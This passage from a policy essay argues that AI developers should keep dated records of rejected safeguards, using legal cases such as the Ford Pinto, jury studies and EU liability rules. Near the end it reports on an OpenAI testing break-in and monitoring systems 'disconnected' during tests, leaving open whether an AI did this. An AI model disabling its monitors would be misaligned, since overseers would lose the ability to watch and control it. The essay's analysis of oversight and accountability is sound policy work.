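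The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If a risk report covers a model past that threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must get an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, because "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

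The private wording is good evidence that the people who wrote the report knew the factor might exceed 2. It is much weaker evidence of why the public didn't learn this. The writers may have thought one central estimate was clearer than a discussion of its uncertainty, or preferred a reassuring sentence. Confidentiality could explain why Anthropic withheld the underlying figures, but it is harder to see what a competitor would have gained from a plain statement that the company was unsure.

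Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by checking the evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

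### Reading a safety case for intent

Suppose the chatbot firm's safety case includes a short entry from March saying that the product manager considered a detector and rejected it because it would cost £3 million and avert £1 million of harm. A subscriber is injured in June. The entry shows that the manager knew of the harm and the remedy and chose to leave the remedy out. It also gives her reason, recorded before the injury. Without the entry, a critic would need a court order to learn this, and the manager would have to ask a jury to trust her memory.

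But the firm wrote the document to get its product approved. Even if the calculation is correct, the manager might have rejected the helpline message because she worried it would shorten conversations. One way to check is to look at her other decisions. If she had approved several precautions with a ratio of 5 and rejected only the one that interrupted subscribers, cost would be a poor explanation.

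A firm can also hide its choice to leave out a safety feature by narrowing the scope of the safety case. If it writes that the app is for "adults seeking light entertainment", people in crisis fall outside the argument and the firm doesn't have to mention a crisis detector. The document could still be clear, well sourced and accurate. A reviewer would have to compare the stated scope with data on who uses the app, and ask whether the firm had seen that data.

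A polished safety case is therefore weak evidence of good faith, particularly where the law requires every firm to have one. If 95% of careful firms produce a convincing document and so do 80% of firms that knowingly accept the harm, the document has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84. It would lower a 20% suspicion that a firm knowingly accepted the harm to only about 17%. The drafts are likely to be more informative. If the March draft listed "no detector" as an unanswered defeater and the final version in April left it out, with no new test or safeguard in between, the firm would have to explain the deletion.

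## Records that would make the judgement fair

The manager's March entry about the detector was part of a safety case, which most AI developers have no duty to write. They could still keep decision records, which are dated notes of which safeguard they considered, who decided against it, why, and on what evidence.

Developers would need to keep such records only for safeguards against serious harm. A lab that documented every small choice would produce many notes that nobody reads.

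### What goes into a decision record

The table shows two records that the chatbot firm might have written about its self-harm detector. All the details are invented. In both, the firm keeps selling the app without a detector.

| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Detector that spots signs of self-harm and shows a helpline number | The same |
| Risk | About 20 serious injuries a year that a detector might prevent | The same |
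| Test results | Eight-week trial: 90% of alerts false; 40% of people in real distress closed the app when the message appeared | Eight-week trial: 30% of alerts false; calls to the helpline doubled |
| Costs and side effects | £400,000 a year; distressed people may end up talking to nobody | £400,000 a year; flagged subscribers spend 20% less time in the app |
| Alternatives | Training the chatbot to suggest help in its own words | None |
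| What covers the gap | The retrained chatbot, from 1 April | Nothing |
| Who decided, and why | Product manager, because two psychiatrists advised that the message would do harm | Product manager, because the fall in use would hurt subscription income |
| Who dissented | An engineer, who wanted both measures | The same engineer, who warned that people would be hurt |
| Date | 12 March | 12 March |
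| What would reopen the decision | The chatbot failing to offer help in more than 5% of monthly tests | A rival launching a detector |

In the second version, the manager knew of the danger and had a cheap remedy that seemed to work, but she rejected it to protect the firm's income. If a subscriber hurt himself in June, a California jury could reasonably find that she had consciously disregarded his safety.

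In the first version, she thought the detector would do more harm than good, and she arranged something else. She may have been careless, perhaps because the eight-week trial was too short or because she should have asked more than two psychiatrists. But the two sides could argue about that using the trial data instead of guessing at her motives.

The last row lets a court check what the manager did afterwards. Suppose the retrained chatbot failed to offer help in 12% of the tests in May, and she saw the result and did nothing. The innocent record would then count against her, because she had written down in March what should change her mind.

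Some of the other fields guard against particular excuses. A manager who has to list alternatives can't easily claim that the only choice was between an expensive detector and nothing. Naming whatever covers the gap exposes the common mistake of each team assuming that another has dealt with the problem. A note of the dissent shows what the decision-maker had heard and protects the engineer if the firm later tries to blame the people who built the app.

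A firm that never thought of a detector would have no record of rejecting one. To reveal such an oversight, the firm would also need an index of the serious harms it had considered, with a safeguard or a decision record for each. If self-harm were missing from the index, that would be some evidence that nobody had thought of it. An entry for self-harm with neither a safeguard nor a decision record would show that somebody knew of the danger and did nothing about it.

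### When written reasons count against their authors

A lawyer might well advise the manager not to write any of this down. Even the first record shows that she expected injuries and knew of a possible remedy, and a claimant's lawyer could read only those two lines to a jury.

The usual cautionary tale is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because its cost-benefit analysis found them unprofitable. Ford estimated in that analysis that a change costing $11 a vehicle would cost $137.5 million in total and bring benefits of $49.6 million, valuing each death at $200,000. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely injured in a Pinto fire at 13. The court later cut the award to $3.5 million.

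In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz argued that people had badly misread the memo. Ford had prepared it for a rule the federal traffic safety agency was considering, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, on Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, summarises Schwartz as finding that the memo was about American cars in general, not Pintos. The arithmetic supports him, because at $11 each, $137.5 million would pay for 12.5 million vehicles, while Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at just over two million.

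The memo was poor evidence of why Ford had left the Pinto's tank as it was. Accounts differ on whether Grimshaw's jury saw it, and the misreading doesn't clear Ford, since the case also included evidence from crash tests of the car. Critics would find it harder to link a document to the wrong decision if it named the product, the safeguard and the harm at the top.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing costs against lives. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a story about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. In the main versions, the change would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths. Participants learned that the courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design. They then read standard instructions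 on punitive damages and said whether they would award any, and how much. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* describes a sequel with 206 people that added two versions. The table uses the figures in his *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
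| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with examples of similar ones that had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most discouraging. The company used the regulator's value for a life, $3 million. At that value, the ten lives came to $30 million and the change cost $40 million, so the company was right to reject it. Yet the median award was ten times as high as for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention.

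However, the companies in this comparison also differed in what they knew. The one that did no analysis did not believe the risk "would be significant", while the others had estimated how many people would die. Participants may have punished the others for that knowledge, which is a proper consideration in awarding punitive damages. This could explain why the median award rose from $1 million to $3.5 million, but it can't explain the further rise to $10 million, because the companies with those two higher awards had both estimated the deaths.

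The participants also answered a survey instead of sitting through a trial, so they heard no competing experts and didn't deliberate. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that the finding should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy. He described the memo as Ford's decision not to make an $11 change to each Pinto, a reading that Schwartz had disputed nine years earlier.

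The chatbot's manager has less reason to keep quiet than her lawyer might think, because 85% of participants in the experiment still imposed punitive damages on a company that had done no analysis. The company that fared best could show that similar analyses had led it to adopt other safety measures. A developer should therefore record the safeguards it accepts as well as those it rejects.

General Motors shows what can happen when a company discourages frank writing. An internal memo told staff to avoid a long list of words and phrases in their reports, including "defect", "problem", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". A faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and stop the airbags from inflating, but GM officials classified it as a matter of customer convenience. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't begin one until 2014. GM attributed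 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. Juries had punished GM for earlier risk analyses, and Viscusi thinks the resulting fear of lawsuits probably shaped this culture, though he accepts that nobody has established the link.

Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that tests its model for a danger may find evidence that the model causes harm, and the test would then show that the developer knew. The evidence and the knowledge both make a lawsuit more expensive, so the developer has a reason not to run the test, or to stop looking after the first worrying result. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have similar reasons, but regulators can require them to test and report. The new state AI laws impose reporting duties, but these only partly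 fill the gap for AI developers.

A developer can also use its testing to show that it took care, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case. The parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It will need good records to prove that. A firm that runs no tests avoids having to hand over test results to a claimant, but it also loses the chance to show them to a jury as evidence of care.

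### Protecting honest records

American law already gives some protection to firms that improve safety after an injury. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if the chatbot firm adds a detector after a subscriber is injured, the subscriber can't use the change to prove that the firm was negligent or that the app was defective. Without the rule, a firm might put off an obvious repair for fear that it would be treated as an admission of fault.

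*§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, part of a legal reference work, explains that the rule covers new safety devices, redesigned products, changed warnings and the dismissal of an employee. But it generally doesn't cover a study or review that a company carries out after an accident. So the rule would protect the firm's installation of the detector, but a jury might still see its honest report on why it had lacked one. The rule wouldn't protect the March decision record either, because the manager wrote it before the injury.

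A claimant may also introduce a later repair for other purposes, such as proving that a safeguard was feasible if the firm denies it. Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, note that one reason for the rule is to keep hindsight from swaying jurors, but that claimants often find ways to use such evidence. California's version is even narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, in which the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness.

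Viscusi wants to go much further and create a safe harbour, which would give companies legal protection under certain conditions. A company's analysis would have to follow the methods of federal regulators and use the Department of Transportation's value for a life, which was $9.1 million when he wrote. If a safeguard's costs exceeded its benefits on that basis, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the claimant couldn't introduce it independently. A company that refused a safeguard whose benefits exceeded its costs would get no protection.

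The high value this proposal places on a life makes it demanding. At $9.1 million each, the ten lives in Viscusi's experiment would be worth $91 million, so the carmaker could not have justified refusing to spend $40 million. His scheme is less suitable for AI because carmakers have decades of crash statistics, whereas a developer estimating the chance that its model will help somebody build a weapon may be guessing. A small change in that guess could win the developer protection.

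It also seems unfair to let only the company decide whether the jury sees the analysis. A narrower protection for decision records might be enough. The claimant could use the record to show what the firm knew and chose, but the judge would require the lawyers to present all of it and would tell the jury that weighing costs isn't wrongful in itself. The jury would then judge the chatbot's manager on her reasons, which would still look terrible in the second version of her record.

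Another approach is to make fault matter less. Under strict liability, an AI developer would pay for certain harms however careful it had been. A no-fault scheme lets injured people claim from a fund without suing anyone, as New Zealand has done for accidents since the 1970s. Supporters argue that developers have less reason to avoid learning about the risks if they will have to pay anyway.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. A developer would also have a stronger reason to avoid evidence that its model had caused the harm, since that might be the only thing left to dispute. His example is a developer choosing how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. If it runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that the attackers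 used it. If it lets anyone download the model, which is the more dangerous kind of release, the victims may never find out that it was used.

Claimants would also have less reason to search a company's files if they could win without proving carelessness. Lawsuits sometimes reveal hidden dangers, and the public would learn about fewer of them. A no-fault fund would probably reduce these searches further, unless it had its own investigators.

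Confidential filing would avoid some of these difficulties. Viscusi suggests that carmakers could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which might review and approve them. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to check that AI developers are investigating risks properly before anybody gets hurt. A developer could give each decision record to such a body on the day of the decision. An inspector could then object while the safeguard could still be added, and a court would later have a copy that nobody could have rewritten.

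American hospitals already have something similar. A 2005 law lets them send reports about medical errors to patient safety organisations, and these reports are generally privileged, so claimants can't obtain them. The patient's own medical record doesn't get this protection. An equivalent rule for AI might protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong while leaving its chat logs, test results and original decision records open to the court. The drawback is that the public has to trust an inspector whose work it can't see.

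### What a missing record means

Economists have a theory of why silence should count against people who could speak. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, in equal numbers. Each seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but can't lie. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, which is 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal it. The silent sellers would then average 2, which gives those with a 3 a reason to speak. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 speak as well. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer that any silent seller has the worst product.

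*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on what they knew. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders who withheld information generally expected this and took advantage of it.

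Outsiders may be too trusting when a developer publishes nothing about a missing safeguard. But the theory assumes that disclosure has no downside for the seller and that everyone knows the seller has the information. An AI developer may be silent because disclosure would help attackers or competitors, or because it has no record to disclose.

A duty to keep decision records would remove that last explanation and make a missing record much more informative. To use invented figures, suppose that without such a duty, 95% of firms that accept the harm have no record of rejecting a detector, and neither do 90% of other firms. A critic who initially put the chance that a firm accepts the harm at 5% would barely change that estimate after finding no record. If the law required a record, perhaps only 30% of firms that accept the harm and 5% of other firms would lack one. A missing record would then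 be six times as likely at a firm that accepts the harm, and the critic's estimate would rise to 24%. That is still far from proof, since some firms are just disorganised.

Courts treat a destroyed record differently from one that never existed. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules applies to electronic information that a party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. If the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it, the judge may order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before telling jurors to assume it was unfavourable to that party. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, describes this intent requirement as a single standard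 for the whole federal system.

Before the new Rule 37(e) took effect in December 2015, several federal appeal courts had allowed the assumption that lost evidence was damaging even when the loss was careless, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The committee that drafted the new rule reasoned that even gross negligence "does not logically support" that assumption, in a note quoted by Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*. This is sensible, because a careless company loses helpful documents as well as harmful ones. The new rule didn't change the law on physical evidence.

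When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought an antitrust case against Google, Google left employees to decide for themselves whether to preserve internal chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours by default. In 2023 the judge found that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used in the case, and he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic. An AI developer whose staff discuss safeguards in disappearing messages runs the same risk once it expects to be sued.

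On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general formally asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. The request covers any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations relating to additional safeguards" for testing, such as extra human monitoring. It also covers material on everyone involved. The attorneys general warn that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it fails to preserve the evidence and a lawsuit follows.

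The attorneys general allege that OpenAI tested its models without reasonable controls, and attribute this to its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. OpenAI has since defended its response to the break-in as extensive and transparent. Inability and unwillingness describe very different states of mind. If OpenAI's files contain a June recommendation to monitor the cyber tests and a manager's reply, these could make up most of a decision record. If the files contain nothing like this, an oversight becomes more likely, provided that OpenAI kept everything.

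The letter also quotes a press report that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in earlier tests. That leaves open who or what disconnected them. If staff did it, a decision record would have given their names and reasons, but a preservation letter can only save documents that already exist.

European law will soon put companies that withhold their records at a disadvantage in court. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise.

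Suppose an injured subscriber in Germany has transcripts in which the chatbot ignores his distress. At his request, the court orders the firm to disclose its records on self-harm detectors, and the firm refuses. The court would then presume that the app was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused his injury if the injury was of a kind that typically results from such a defect. He could win compensation without anyone learning why the manager left the detector out.

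The duty covers only evidence the company has, so a firm that never wrote anything down could truthfully say it had nothing to disclose. But it might still lose. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court must presume one once he shows that a defect is likely. A firm that had kept a record like the first version could use it to try to rebut that presumption. The directive also protects companies that improve their products, since a court can't find an app defective solely because a better version came out later.

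### Trade secrets, records written for show and small developers

Decision records could help attackers find missing safeguards and show competitors how a filter works. Under the European directive, courts must order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and may keep trade secrets confidential during and after a case. A developer could also publish a short version with the date, the type of safeguard and the general reason, and keep the technical details for a regulator. If revealing a gap would be dangerous, the developer could delay the public version until it had closed the gap.

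Firms can also use secrecy as a pretext. In the United States, communications with a lawyer to get legal advice are usually privileged, so a firm may be tempted to send every awkward safety discussion through its legal department. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a claimant could still ask the engineer what the trial found, but would have a harder time learning what the manager thought of it. Firms could avoid much of this problem by having engineers and managers write the decision record and keeping legal advice in a separate document.

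A record written for show is harder to deal with. Once managers know that courts will read these documents, they will learn which reasons sound respectable, and a few careful edits could turn the second version of the table into the first. The best protection is to require details that someone else can check, such as whether the trial produced 90% false alarms and what the psychiatrists advised. It would also be suspicious if the firm retrained its chatbot three months late and never ran the monthly tests. A court can compare the stated reason with the manager's other decisions, much as it would with a safety case.

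Small developers can't afford a committee for every missing filter, but a three-person company could answer the ten questions on a single page. "We can't afford a proper trial" is an acceptable entry if it's true. Open-source projects often have a rough equivalent already, because volunteers discuss proposed changes in public and the website keeps the dates. A closed proposal for a safety filter, with the maintainers' objections underneath, may be more informative than anything a large lab publishes.

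The European directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't require a student who releases a small language model as a hobby to hand over records. The exemption doesn't cover a firm that builds the student's model into a companion chatbot and charges for subscriptions. That firm would have to keep its own record of why it didn't add a detector, and it couldn't give as its reason that the model came without one.
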